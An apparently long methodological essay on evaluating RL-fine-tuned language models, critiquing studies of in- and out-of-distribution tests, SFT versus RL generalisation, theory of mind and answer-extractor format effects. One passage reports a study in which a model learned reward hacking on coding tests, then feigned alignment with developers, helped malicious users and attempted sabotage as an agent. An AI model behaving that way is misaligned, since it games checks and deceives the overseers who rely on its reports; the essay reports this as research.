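Adding varied levels would help an in-distribution test much less. Suppose 2% of levels have a randomly placed coin, and an agent that always runs right collects 55% of those coins and all the others. It then collects $0.98 + 0.02 \times 0.55 = 99.1\%$ of all coins, against 100% for an agent that seeks the coin. On 500 random levels, the two would differ by four or five coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the general point that if the situations that separate the intended goal from a substitute are rare in training, pursuing the substitute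 is nearly optimal on average. An evaluator who suspects a particular substitute should score those situations separately.

The CoinRun result shows that an agent can score perfectly in distribution while following the wrong rule, but it does not establish how often this happens in language models. The CoinRun agents were small networks trained from scratch on one game. A language model starts fine-tuning with tendencies from pretraining, which may favour the intended rule or a different wrong one.

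### The Oracle Performance Gap

A more direct challenge to held-out tests of language models comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. They used GRPO to train one copy of a model on a benchmark's training split and another, which they call the oracle, on its test split. They then scored both on the test split. The Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) is the difference as a share of the oracle's accuracy:

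$$\mathrm{OPG} = \frac{\text{accuracy of oracle} - \text{accuracy of standard model}}{\text{accuracy of oracle}}$$

They started from the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Besides MATH, they used GSM8K (school word problems), DeepScaler (about 40,000 mathematics problems, many from competitions) and HeadQA (multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical exams). All figures below are percentages.

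| Benchmark | Model | Before training | Trained on training split | Trained on test split | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.20 | 64.62 | 64.62 | 0.00 |
| MATH | 7B | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K | 3B | 83.02 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.07 |
| GSM8K | 7B | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16 |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 33.38 | 35.22 | 34.95 | −0.77 |
| DeepScaler | 7B | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66 |
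| HeadQA | 3B | 54.96 | 67.24 | 67.57 | 0.49 |
| HeadQA | 7B | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53 |

Training on the test questions gave almost no advantage. The advantage also stayed below 2% with Llama-3-8B, with other reasoning benchmarks, and with different drift penalties and sampling temperatures. Chen and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are too repetitive to measure generalisation, and that testing on unseen questions is no longer enough.

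The measurements are useful, but this conclusion doesn't follow from them. On MATH, the 7B model gained 5.24 points on questions it hadn't trained on, and the oracle gained 5.20 points on questions it had trained on. Successful generalisation within $P$ would also produce similar gains. A method that generalised perfectly would have an OPG of zero on every benchmark, so every benchmark would look weak by this measure.

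The gap isn't always negligible either. When trained on only 10% of the training split, the 3B model scored 82.95% on GSM8K and 62.98% on HeadQA. Those scores imply gaps of 5.7% and 6.8%, although Chen and colleagues describe the gap as low at every training size. So the test could detect the effect of too few training questions on these two benchmarks.

A small gap could also arise because training mostly made existing skills more reliable. On MATH, training on a tenth of the training split brought the 7B model to 73.64%, close to its final score. Some researchers have claimed that training on a single example can match training on a whole dataset, one of the surprising results that *Mirage or Method?* set out to explain. HeadQA may be similar. Before training, the 7B model scored lower than the 3B model, which suggests a problem with answer format more than a lack of medical knowledge.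 Training on either split could fix the format problem.

Contamination would be more damaging, because then neither split would be unseen. Chen and colleagues argue against it by pointing out that the trained models clearly beat the untrained ones. This doesn't rule contamination out, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B clearly beat its untrained version even after training on random rewards. The Llama results make contamination less likely to be the full explanation, but a stronger check would repeat the comparison on newly generated problems, like those in *Reasoning or Memorization?*.

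Chen and colleagues contrast the small gaps after reinforcement learning with gaps of 4.66% to 36.04% after SFT. On MATH, the 7B model scored 42.00% after SFT on worked solutions from the training split and 64.20% after SFT on the test split, a relative gap of 34.58%. But it scored 68.80% before any fine-tuning, so even SFT on the test questions made it worse at them. In seven of the eight comparisons, the model scored no higher after SFT on the test split than before fine-tuning. On HeadQA the two scores are identical to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. Because SFT made the models worse in most cases, these gaps are a poor guide to the gap to expect from a successful method.

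### Difficulty, distance and changed rules

Chen and colleagues' separate claim that averages hide failures is better supported. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort MATH problems into five difficulty levels and trained a specialist on each. The five 7B specialists had similar averages across all levels, between 78.6% and 80.1%. But on level 5 problems, the level 5 specialist beat the average of the other four by 9.1 points, compared with a 2.6-point lead for the level 1 specialist on level 1 problems.

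However, they measured those scores on the training questions, so each specialist had already been trained on the questions from its own level. They also tested the models on held-out questions, and chose each model's checkpoint by its overall score on that same test. The 7B models had the following results at level 5.

| Model | Level 5, training questions | Level 5, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
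| Untrained | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| Trained on level 1 | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| Trained on level 2 | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| Trained on level 3 | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| Trained on level 4 | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Trained on level 5 | 64.0% | 52.5% |

The level-5 specialist gained 12 points on questions it had practised and 2.5 on new ones. The held-out scores are all multiples of 2.5 points, which fits a test of 40 questions per level, so the gain on new questions is probably one more correct answer. The large gap at level 5 looks more like memorisation than a difference in how well the specialists generalise across levels. A held-out test reported by level is the right way to find this kind of gap between practised and unseen questions.

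Chen and colleagues also claim that training on hard problems transfers to easy ones but not the reverse. They note that the 7B model trained on level 5 scored 94.5% on level 1, while the one trained on level 1 scored 52.0% on level 5. But the untrained model scored 95.5% and 52.0% on the same questions, so neither trained model had improved on the other's level. The 3B results support the claim better. On held-out questions from all levels, the 3B models trained on levels 4 and 5 both averaged 78.5%, compared with 72.0% for those trained on levels 1 and 2 and 69.0% for the untrained model.

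The next experiment used models trained on 2,000 problems from the centre of one cluster of similar texts. The remaining problems were sorted into five bins by embedding distance from the training set, and 80 problems were drawn from each bin. The table shows the change in accuracy from the untrained model, in percentage points.

| Model | Closest bin | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
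| 3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues describe the negative values as a collapse below the untrained model. With 80 questions in a bin, each question counts for 1.25 points, so the losses in the farthest bin equal three questions for the 3B model and two for the 7B. The figures appear to average repeated runs, because a gain of 7.25 points is 5.8 questions, which a single run could not produce. The general set-up describes ten runs per reported result, though this table has no confidence intervals. Repeated runs reduce the randomness from sampling answers, but not the uncertainty from having only 80 questions. If a model newly solved four questions and newly failed six, the standard error of its 2.50-point loss would be about 4 points.

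The downward trend is more convincing than the losses. Five unrelated numbers have a 1 in 120 chance of falling in descending order, and both models show that order, although they were tested on the same questions, so the two results are not independent. Training on a narrow set of problems probably helped less on problems further from that set. This is a reason to doubt an in-distribution score when deployment will differ from training, but it doesn't make the score wrong for $P$.

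In the last test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote MATH problems around a false rule stated in the prompt. In one problem, the task is to find the number of divisors of 12 by adding the usual factors instead of multiplying them. Since $12 = 2^2 \times 3$, the required answer is $3 + 2 = 5$, but the tested model answered 6. The trained 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the rewritten ones, and the trained 3B model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

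Three doctoral students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 95% solvable, so unsolvable problems can explain only a small part of the fall. Their criteria did not include whether Gemini's reference answers were correct. Chen and colleagues call the result definitive evidence that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning, but a model that only recited would be unlikely to score 41.2% when credit required applying the false rule.

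The comparison also omits the untrained models' scores on the rewritten problems, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning weakened the ability to follow an unusual rule, improved it or had no effect on it. The test does show that a score of 74.8% on MATH poorly predicts accuracy on problems with altered rules.

### Where an in-distribution test suffices

An in-distribution test is a good way to compare two training algorithms on one task if the claim is only that algorithm A produces higher accuracy than algorithm B on questions from $P$. Contamination and a badly chosen scoring rule can still distort the comparison, and one run of each algorithm is rarely enough. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model with three random seeds and found that accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or training recipe. This invalidated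 five conclusions the researchers had already written down. Reasoning length was much steadier, at 132 to 152 words, so the number of runs needed depends on what the evaluator measures.

*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) reviews evidence that rankings of algorithms change with the environment and the length of training. It recommends stating the training and evaluation environments explicitly and comparing algorithms only on the evaluation environments. A claim that one algorithm is better in general needs tests on several tasks, even if each test uses its own task's training distribution.

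An in-distribution test is also enough to check whether a model has memorised its training questions, because the check compares its scores on those questions with its scores on new ones from the same distribution. If the model does poorly on the new questions, a developer who needs it for questions of that kind can also reject the training recipe without testing the model on harder ones.

The last case is a narrow, stable deployment, such as the firm's database tool. The firm can sample real questions at random, the checking program measures what staff need, and next month's questions will probably resemble last month's. The firm should still score rare requests separately where an error would be serious, and draw a new sample when the database or its users change.

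## What an out-of-distribution result shows

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to calculate income tax under one country's rates. The developer then writes a shifted test set, T, in which every prompt states different rates, and the model gets 70% of the answers right. It's tempting to conclude that the model has learned a general rule, namely to apply whatever rates the prompt gives. That conclusion needs five premises:

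- T differs in the relevant respect. If the new rates differ only for very high incomes, a model that ignores the prompt will still get most answers right.
- The untrained model could not already do it. If the model scored 68% on T before fine-tuning, training added almost nothing.
- In-distribution skill does not explain the score. Fine-tuning may have improved the model's arithmetic, which helps under any rates, even if the model follows the stated rates no more often than before.
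- Other shifts agree. A model that copes with new rates may still fail when the prompt adds another tax band.
- The developer chose the checkpoint without looking at T. Otherwise 70% may be the luckiest of many scores.

Every one of these premises matters in a dispute over whether reinforcement learning generalises better than SFT.

### The card game and the street routes

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning on a card game and a navigation task. They first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images, with SFT. From that checkpoint, they trained one copy with more SFT and another with reinforcement learning, using equal computation. For reinforcement learning, they used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO that compares each answer's reward with a second network's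 prediction instead of a group average.

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model sees four cards and has to write a formula that uses each card's number once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the shifted test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new values. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) works under the training rule, while 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3 works under the new one. Every shifted game contained at least one face card, so a model that kept using the old values would fail.

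In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through real streets. It trained with compass commands such as "north", but the shifted test required relative ones such as "left". Both tasks had a text version and an image version. The table gives percentage scores under the changed rules.

| Task | Score | Shared starting checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
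|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | games solved | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | games solved | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | correct steps | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | correct steps | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Chu and colleagues also changed the images while keeping the rules. A model trained on black suits and tested on red ones improved from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning but fell to 13.7% with more SFT. For navigation, they trained on routes in New York and tested on 18 routes in nine cities. Reinforcement learning raised the number of routes completed from 3 (16.7%) to 14 (77.8%), and SFT lowered it to 2 (11.1%). The loss after SFT was a single route, while the gain after reinforcement learning is too large to put down to chance.

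The design is good because Chu and colleagues measured the starting checkpoint, so we know what each method added, and tested several shifts, which all gave results in the same direction. But the gain in the text card game was only 3.5 points, and the model still failed 85% of games under the new rule. The gain also depended on the number of attempts. A checking program flagged wrong formulas, and the model could try again, up to five times in the main experiments. Reinforcement learning improved the shifted score by 0.48 points with one attempt and by 5.99 points with ten.

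In the image version of the card game, SFT never learned the original rule well. Chu and colleagues tried ten more settings, and none produced a rising trend beyond a 30% success rate. A low score under the new rule is weak evidence of memorisation when the model hadn't mastered the old rule either.

### How the checkpoint changes the verdict

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, reproduced the main result with a Llama model and Qwen2.5-7B, and also tested many checkpoints during training. In the card game, Llama's score under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140, although SFT ran to checkpoint 1,100. Qwen's peaked at checkpoint 120, and its run continued to 800. After the peak, loss on questions from the training distribution kept falling and accuracy kept rising, so a developer watching only those numbers would have seen no reason to stop.

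Jin and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning from different SFT checkpoints. It restored much of the lost skill but never exceeded the peak reached during SFT. It helped only when it started from a middle range of checkpoints, roughly 420 to 1,200 for Llama. They attribute this to the balance of rewards, because PPO learns poorly when nearly every answer fails or nearly every answer succeeds. They conclude that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" is an oversimplification. In their view, Chu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with an SFT model that had already trained for too long.

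However, Jin and colleagues found the SFT peak by looking at the shifted test, which breaks the premise about checkpoints. Early checkpoints scored, for example, 17.1% at checkpoint 100, 17.5% at 140 and 15.0% at 150. The text describes a test of 24 problems, but these percentages fit the 234 listed in the experimental settings, which would make them 40, 41 and 35 solved games. The standard error of each score is about 2.5 percentage points, so the exact location of the peak is mostly noise, and its height probably slightly overstates SFT's performance. The peak also doesn't always come early. When Qwen trained on matrix rank and was tested on determinants, its best SFT checkpoint was number 650, and SFT ended at 800.

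The long decline in the card game is more convincing than the peak itself, and it's consistent with what Chu and colleagues measured. From their shared checkpoint, more SFT lowered the shifted score and reinforcement learning raised it. The two papers differ over the right comparison. SFT's peak shows the best model SFT can produce, but not the model a developer will get, because a developer who has no shifted test and relies on in-distribution loss would train past the peak. Jin and colleagues accept this, and describe reinforcement learning as an automatic remedy that spares developers a manual search for the best SFT checkpoint.

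### Fixed prompts and worked reasoning

Another explanation for the SFT result is that the training prompts never changed. If every prompt says that a king counts as 10, the model can ignore that sentence and still produce every training answer. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

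Their test was a "fake environment", in which the prompt states a new rule but the scoring still follows the old one. After ordinary SFT, Llama-3.1-8B solved 71% of card games under the training rule and none when face cards counted as 5. In the fake version it scored 68%, so the model had kept its skill at the game but was still applying the old card values. In Sokoban, where the test renamed the four moves, the same model scored 92% with the original names, 0% with new ones and 90% in the fake version.

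Lin and colleagues then varied the prompts during training. For example, face cards counted as 8 in some games and 9 in others. Separately, they replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. The table gives the percentage of card games that Llama solved.

| Training | Trained rule (10) | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Some numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
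| SFT, fixed prompts, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| SFT, varied prompts, answers only | 82 | 64 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| SFT, fixed prompts, reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 80 | 18 |
| SFT, varied prompts, reasoning | 97 | 93 | 89 | 82 | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92 | 87 | 76 | 65 | 37 |

The second row shows a weakness in the original rule change. With varied prompts, the model did fairly well when face cards counted as 5, but solved only 6% of games when they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Those values require the model to follow a new instruction and to calculate with numbers above 10, which it had never done in training. The shift that Chu and colleagues used therefore changes both the rule and the difficulty, and a low score doesn't show which change caused the failure.

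The last two rows suggest that SFT can match reinforcement learning, but the comparison has problems. Lin and colleagues took the worked reasoning from a different model, Qwen3-8B, which they had trained on the same task by reinforcement learning, so the SFT results depended partly on reinforcement learning. They also chose each checkpoint by its average score across the tests, including the shifted ones. In Sokoban, Llama scored only 43% on the original puzzles after reinforcement learning, compared with 99% after the best SFT recipe. Because it did poorly even on the puzzles it had trained on, we can learn little about generalisation from its low scores on shifted puzzles.

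The ranking also depends on the shift and the model. On five-card games, reinforcement learning led 37% to 23% with Llama but trailed 22% to 29% with Qwen.

### Matching the amount of data

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined another inequality between the methods. Reinforcement learning uses several answers to each question, while the usual SFT comparison uses only one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other tasks, covering areas including science, planning and several languages.

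Reinforcement learning raised the average on those twelve tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per question reached similar mathematics scores but did worse on the other tasks. The reinforcement-learning run had sampled eight answers per question, so Hou and colleagues built larger SFT sets to match it:

- A set of about 39,000 examples contained as many correct answers to each question as the reinforcement-learning run had produced. General reasoning rose to slightly below the level of reinforcement learning.
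- A set of about 138,000 examples matched the total number of answers, by adding about 98,000 wrong ones. General reasoning became comparable to that of reinforcement learning.

The source of the answers mattered too. The best large set took 90% of its answers from the model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from Qwen3-14B, a larger model. SFT on this mixture did better than reinforcement learning on general reasoning. This is good evidence that imitation as a training objective doesn't prevent transfer, but here too, a developer would need to run reinforcement learning first to get most of the SFT data.

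Hou and colleagues attribute the effect of scale to the variety of methods in the data. They had another language model label the solution methods in the training answers and found 138, many of them rare. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those sets used rare methods more often, and successfully, on other tasks.

They also prove a version of this for a much simplified network, in which each question has $K$ correct answers and each answer depends on its own clue. The shifted test shows only one clue at a time. After reinforcement learning, the error becomes tiny for every clue as $K$ grows. After SFT, the same is true for answers that make up at least $1/\log K$ of the examples for their question, but accuracy is at most one half for answers that make up $1/K$ or less. The proof assumes that pretraining has already connected each clue to its answer,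 so training only has to teach the network where to look. The result is therefore about using existing knowledge, which may well be what fine-tuning does, rather than learning a new rule.

The measured gains on general reasoning raise a similar doubt. The scores below are percentages on three of the twelve tasks.

| Task | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | SFT on Qwen3-14B answers, one per question |
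|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 9.2 | 45.7 | 1.1 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 10.9 | 42.9 | 42.1 |
| ACP Bench (planning) | 23.3 | 50.1 | 45.3 |

These three tasks account for about four-fifths of the ten-point rise in the average after reinforcement learning. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would give a score of about 10%. A score of 1.1% suggests that the answer extractor often failed to find an answer. If so, some of the apparent difference in reasoning between SFT and reinforcement learning is a difference in answer format, and the untrained model's 9.2% may also understate how many questions it could answer. Reporting the share of responses from which the extractor obtained an answer could settle this. The success of the set with 98,000 wrong answers fits this explanation, although Hou and colleagues suggest instead that wrong answers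 contain useful intermediate steps.

### What survives of the claim

Chu, Jin, Lin and their colleagues all found that long SFT on fixed prompts can leave a model unable to follow a changed rule, even while its in-distribution score stays high or improves. Reinforcement learning from a suitable checkpoint usually does less damage or undoes some of it. So a developer with ordinary SFT data and no out-of-distribution test for choosing a checkpoint has good reason to prefer reinforcement learning.

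The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. SFT did about as well as reinforcement learning when the prompts varied, the examples included reasoning, or both methods had the same amount of data. Reinforcement learning may generalise better in practice largely because it produces varied data during training. That is a real advantage, but to attribute better generalisation to the algorithm itself, an evaluator would need to give both methods comparable data and compare them at similar in-distribution scores.

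### Whether different shifted tests agree

One way to control for in-distribution skill is to check whether a model does better on T than its in-distribution score predicts. Boglioni and colleagues used this idea to test whether good results on one shifted test accompany good results on another. During a fine-tuning run, they scored each checkpoint on an in-distribution test and several shifted ones. A plain correlation between two shifted tests would be misleading, because a model improving at the task will usually improve on both.

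They used partial correlation instead. Let $s_t$ be the in-distribution score at checkpoint $t$, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ the scores on shifted tests A and B. The calculation has three steps. The first is to fit a function $f_A$ that predicts $a_t$ from $s_t$, and another, $f_B$, that predicts $b_t$. The second is to subtract each prediction from the actual score, which leaves the residuals

$$e^A_t = a_t - f_A(s_t), \qquad e^B_t = b_t - f_B(s_t).$$

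The last step is to correlate the two sets of residuals. A positive correlation means that checkpoints that score higher than predicted on A also tend to score higher than predicted on B.

Here is an invented example with straight-line predictions.

| Checkpoint | In-distribution score | A, actual | A, predicted | A, residual | B, actual | B, predicted | B, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
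| 1 | 60 | 52 | 50 | +2 | 49 | 50 | −1 |
| 2 | 70 | 54 | 56 | −2 | 54 | 55 | −1 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | 62 | −2 | 65 | 60 | +5 |
| 4 | 90 | 70 | 68 | +2 | 62 | 65 | −3 |

The "plain" correlation between the scores on A and B is 0.75, because both scores rise as the model gets better at the task. The partial correlation is −0.67, meaning that a checkpoint that does unusually well on A tends to do unusually badly on B.

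Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern in the real data, which came from models judging whether one sentence follows from another. The same two tests could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models showed no clearer agreement. Final scores also varied widely. The figures below are averages over three runs, after fine-tuning on 128 examples from the SNLI dataset. Guessing would score 50% on each test.

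| Model | SNLI (in-distribution) | MNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 69.6 |

The two models score almost the same on MNLI, but OPT 30B is far ahead on SciTail and far behind on PAWS, which contains pairs of sentences with similar words but often different meanings. An evaluator who saw only the MNLI result would conclude that OPT 30B generalises well, but one who saw only the PAWS result would conclude that it doesn't generalise at all. Boglioni and colleagues chose the checkpoints by in-distribution score, so selection on the shifted tests can't explain the contrast.

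These models had only SFT, so the same correlations may not hold for reinforcement learning. The partial correlations are also limited because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent models. And when a model scores near 50% on a test throughout training, its residuals are mostly noise and won't correlate strongly with anything. The large differences in final scores are a better reason than the correlations to use more than one shifted test.

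### Theory of mind

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found similarly conflicting test results after reinforcement learning. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, including when they are wrong. In a typical problem, one character moves an object while another is out of the room, and the model must predict where the absent character will look for it.

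Sarangi and Salam trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on every combination of three datasets: HiToM (stories built from templates), FANToM (conversations) and ExploreToM (narratives designed to be difficult). The reward was 1 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the required format. They chose checkpoints on a validation set and kept a fourth dataset, OpenToM, out of training. They prompted the untrained model in this table to reason step by step. All scores are percentages.

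| Test | Untrained | Trained on HiToM | Trained on FANToM | Trained on ExploreToM | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 44.4 | 82.9 | 41.7 | 37.1 | 81.2 |
| FANToM | 27.0 | 18.5 | 91.5 | 14.5 | 92.0 |
| ExploreToM | 57.5 | 56.9 | 54.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| OpenToM | 59.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 60.0 | 59.4 |

Training greatly improved performance on the trained datasets but had almost no effect on OpenToM scores. The untrained model scored 59.2% on OpenToM when instructed to reason, and the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. Without that instruction, the untrained model scored only 55.3%, and all seven trained models would appear to have improved. The 59.2% score is the fairer baseline because the trained models also reason before answering. The OpenToM test had about 600 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and even the best result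 is hard to distinguish from no change.

The FANToM gain may be less impressive than it looks. The training task had two possible answers, and if the test had the same form, guessing would score about 50%. The untrained model's 27% would then mean that it consistently preferred the wrong option, and training could have raised the score substantially just by reversing that preference. Other FANToM questions ask for a list of the characters who know a fact or could answer a question about it. On these, the model trained on FANToM scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%.

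But a different shift gives a much more positive result. HiToM problems come in four orders. A first-order question asks what Anna believes, and a fourth-order question what Anna believes that Ben believes that Carla believes that David believes. A model trained on the first three orders went from 34.2% to 94.2% on the unseen fourth. Taken alone, this would look like excellent generalisation to harder problems.

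Sarangi and Salam think the model exploited patterns in the templates. They point out that its accuracy rose as the questions became nominally harder, from 73.3% on first-order questions to 77.5% on second-order and 86.7% on third-order. Training on fourth-order questions alone reduced first-order accuracy from 65.8% to 35.0%, which is odd if the model had learned to track beliefs. Their explanation is plausible, but they don't identify the pattern. Suppose the answer to a fourth-order question is usually the object's first location. A model could learn from third-order questions to favour that location without following the chain of beliefs. The fourth-order test would not detect this, because it changes the order but keeps the templates. A better test would use stories in which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

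The negative result on OpenToM also needs checking. A model might fail there because the stories are longer, or because a model of this size can't do much better on them under any training. Sarangi and Salam could have tested this by training another copy on OpenToM itself. If its score reached 90%, the failure to transfer would be clear, but if it stayed near 60%, the test would have had little room to show transfer. It's reasonable to conclude that training this model on the other datasets didn't help with OpenToM, but the paper's title makes a broader claim about small models, which results from one 7-billion-parameter model can't support.

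### Behaviour that the reward never targeted

The shifted tests discussed so far measure some version of the trained skill. Reinforcement learning can also change behaviour that the reward never measured, and an evaluator will miss this without a test for it. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), for example, researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing the intended task, such as by making the tests pass without solving the problem.

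Training did not reward misbehaviour outside those tasks, but the model also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and attempt sabotage when it worked as a coding agent. The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, with prompts that resembled chat conversations. Afterwards the model behaved well on chat-style tests but still misbehaved on agentic ones, where it used tools and acted over many steps.

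The two verdicts are easier to understand once we specify which training distribution the tests are being compared with. Both kinds of test were out of distribution relative to the coding tasks, but the chat tests were close to the distribution of the safety training, while the agentic tests were not. A good score on the chat tests was therefore evidence that safety training had worked on prompts like its own, but poor evidence about how the model would behave as an agent. More varied safety training reduced the problem. Because the researchers deliberately taught the model about the cheats, we can't infer from the experiment how often ordinary training would lead to the same outcome.

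### When to use a shifted test, and which shift to choose

An evaluator needs an out-of-distribution test for any claim that extends beyond questions like those in training. Examples are claims that a model has learned a rule when a shortcut would earn the same reward, that one training method generalises better than another, or that a model will behave safely in settings its safety training didn't cover. A developer also needs one if the model will be deployed on different questions from those in training. The best test is then a sample of the deployment questions, even if they differ from the training questions in several ways at once, because the developer wants to predict a score and doesn't need to explain it.

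Testing a claim about what the model has learned calls for a narrower distribution shift, one that changes what the claim is about and as little else as possible.

| Claim | Shift to use | Comparison to include |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows the rule in the prompt | A new rule, with numbers and difficulty in the trained range | The same answers scored under the old rule |
| The skill extends to harder problems | One kind of difficulty, raised in steps | The untrained model at each step |
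| The model has a general ability, such as theory of mind | Datasets from other sources, and new question formats | The untrained model with the same reasoning instruction, and a copy trained on the new dataset |
| Training on mathematics helps in other subjects | Several other subjects, with separate scores | The share of answers that the extractor can read, before and after training |
| One training method generalises better than another | Several different shifts | Both methods with comparable data and similar in-distribution scores |
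| The model is safe to use as an agent | Agentic tasks unlike the prompts in safety training | Chat tests of the same behaviour |

The card game would test the first claim better if face cards counted as 7 instead of 11, 12 and 13, since the model would need to read the new rule but could do the arithmetic it had practised. To test the second claim, the evaluator should keep face cards at 10 and add a fifth card. If a model passes the first test and fails the second, the developer knows to work on harder arithmetic and can leave the prompts alone.

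## How the scoring rule can create or hide a gain

A different scoring rule can also turn a large gain into a small one, even when the test questions and the model's answers stay the same.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly both before and after training, but the answer extractor finds half of its correct answers before training and nine-tenths after. The score rises 32 points, from 40% to 72%, although the model is no more accurate. An extractor can also hide part of a gain. If it finds only half of the correct answers both before and after training, a real improvement from 60% to 80% appears as one from 30% to 40%.

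### Scoring the same outputs twice

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured this effect on pairs of models that other developers had released. Each pair consisted of a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) and the same model after RLVR on mathematics. Lyu gave both models multiple-choice questions on a wide range of subjects and scored their stored outputs twice.

For one scoring, Lyu used a *harness extractor*, copied from public evaluation or training code. For the other, Lyu wrote a *fixed extractor* that finds any explicitly stated answer, whether it is in a box (a typesetting command that marks the final answer) or in a phrase such as "the answer is B". If it finds no answer, the question counts as wrong. Each extractor gives each model an accuracy, and subtracting the base model's accuracy from the trained model's gives that extractor's gain. Lyu calls the harness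 extractor's gain the *reported gain* and splits it as follows:

$$\text{format gain} = \text{reported gain} - \text{fixed extractor's gain}, \qquad \text{format share} = \frac{\text{format gain}}{\text{reported gain}}.$$

One question from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, asks for a runner's average speed. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends by saying the correct answer is B, 5 m/s. The trained model ends with a B in a box. Both are right, but an extractor that accepts only boxed answers marks only the trained model correct. Over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the measured gain is 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 with the fixed one. The difference, 20.8 points, is the format gain, and the format share is 68% of the 30.6 points.

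Lyu repeated this on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge with two prompts and several harness extractors. Across the 46 comparisons in the main result, the average gain was 22.5 points as reported and 4.0 points under the fixed extractor. Format accounted for 82% of the reported gain, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%.

Training mostly changed where the models put their answers. Among outputs in which the fixed extractor could find an answer, 26.6% of those from the base models contained a box, compared with 58.3% of those from the trained models. On free-form mathematics questions, the base and trained models both used a box in 96–97% of such outputs, and the extractors that look only for boxes showed almost no format gain.

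The 82% includes only comparisons that showed a clear gain under the harness extractor. This probably raises the figure, because a clear gain is more likely when the extractor favours the trained model. When Lyu included every comparison with a non-zero gain under that extractor, the share fell to 75%.

### How far to trust the second reading

The fixed extractor can also miss answers. On the ARC-Challenge outputs, five extractors gave four different results.

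| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH's evaluation code | the last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero's training code | the last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | a box, or an answer stated in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code | a box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The last result is low because neither of Lyu's prompts included an instruction to write such a line. The gain of 1.0 point is probably closer to the truth than the gain of 9.8, because the fixed extractor missed more of the base model's answers. It found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 outputs, against 7 of the trained model's, and Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found the correct letter in 43 of those 56. If the real gain was 1.0 point, format explains 29.6 of the 30.6 points.

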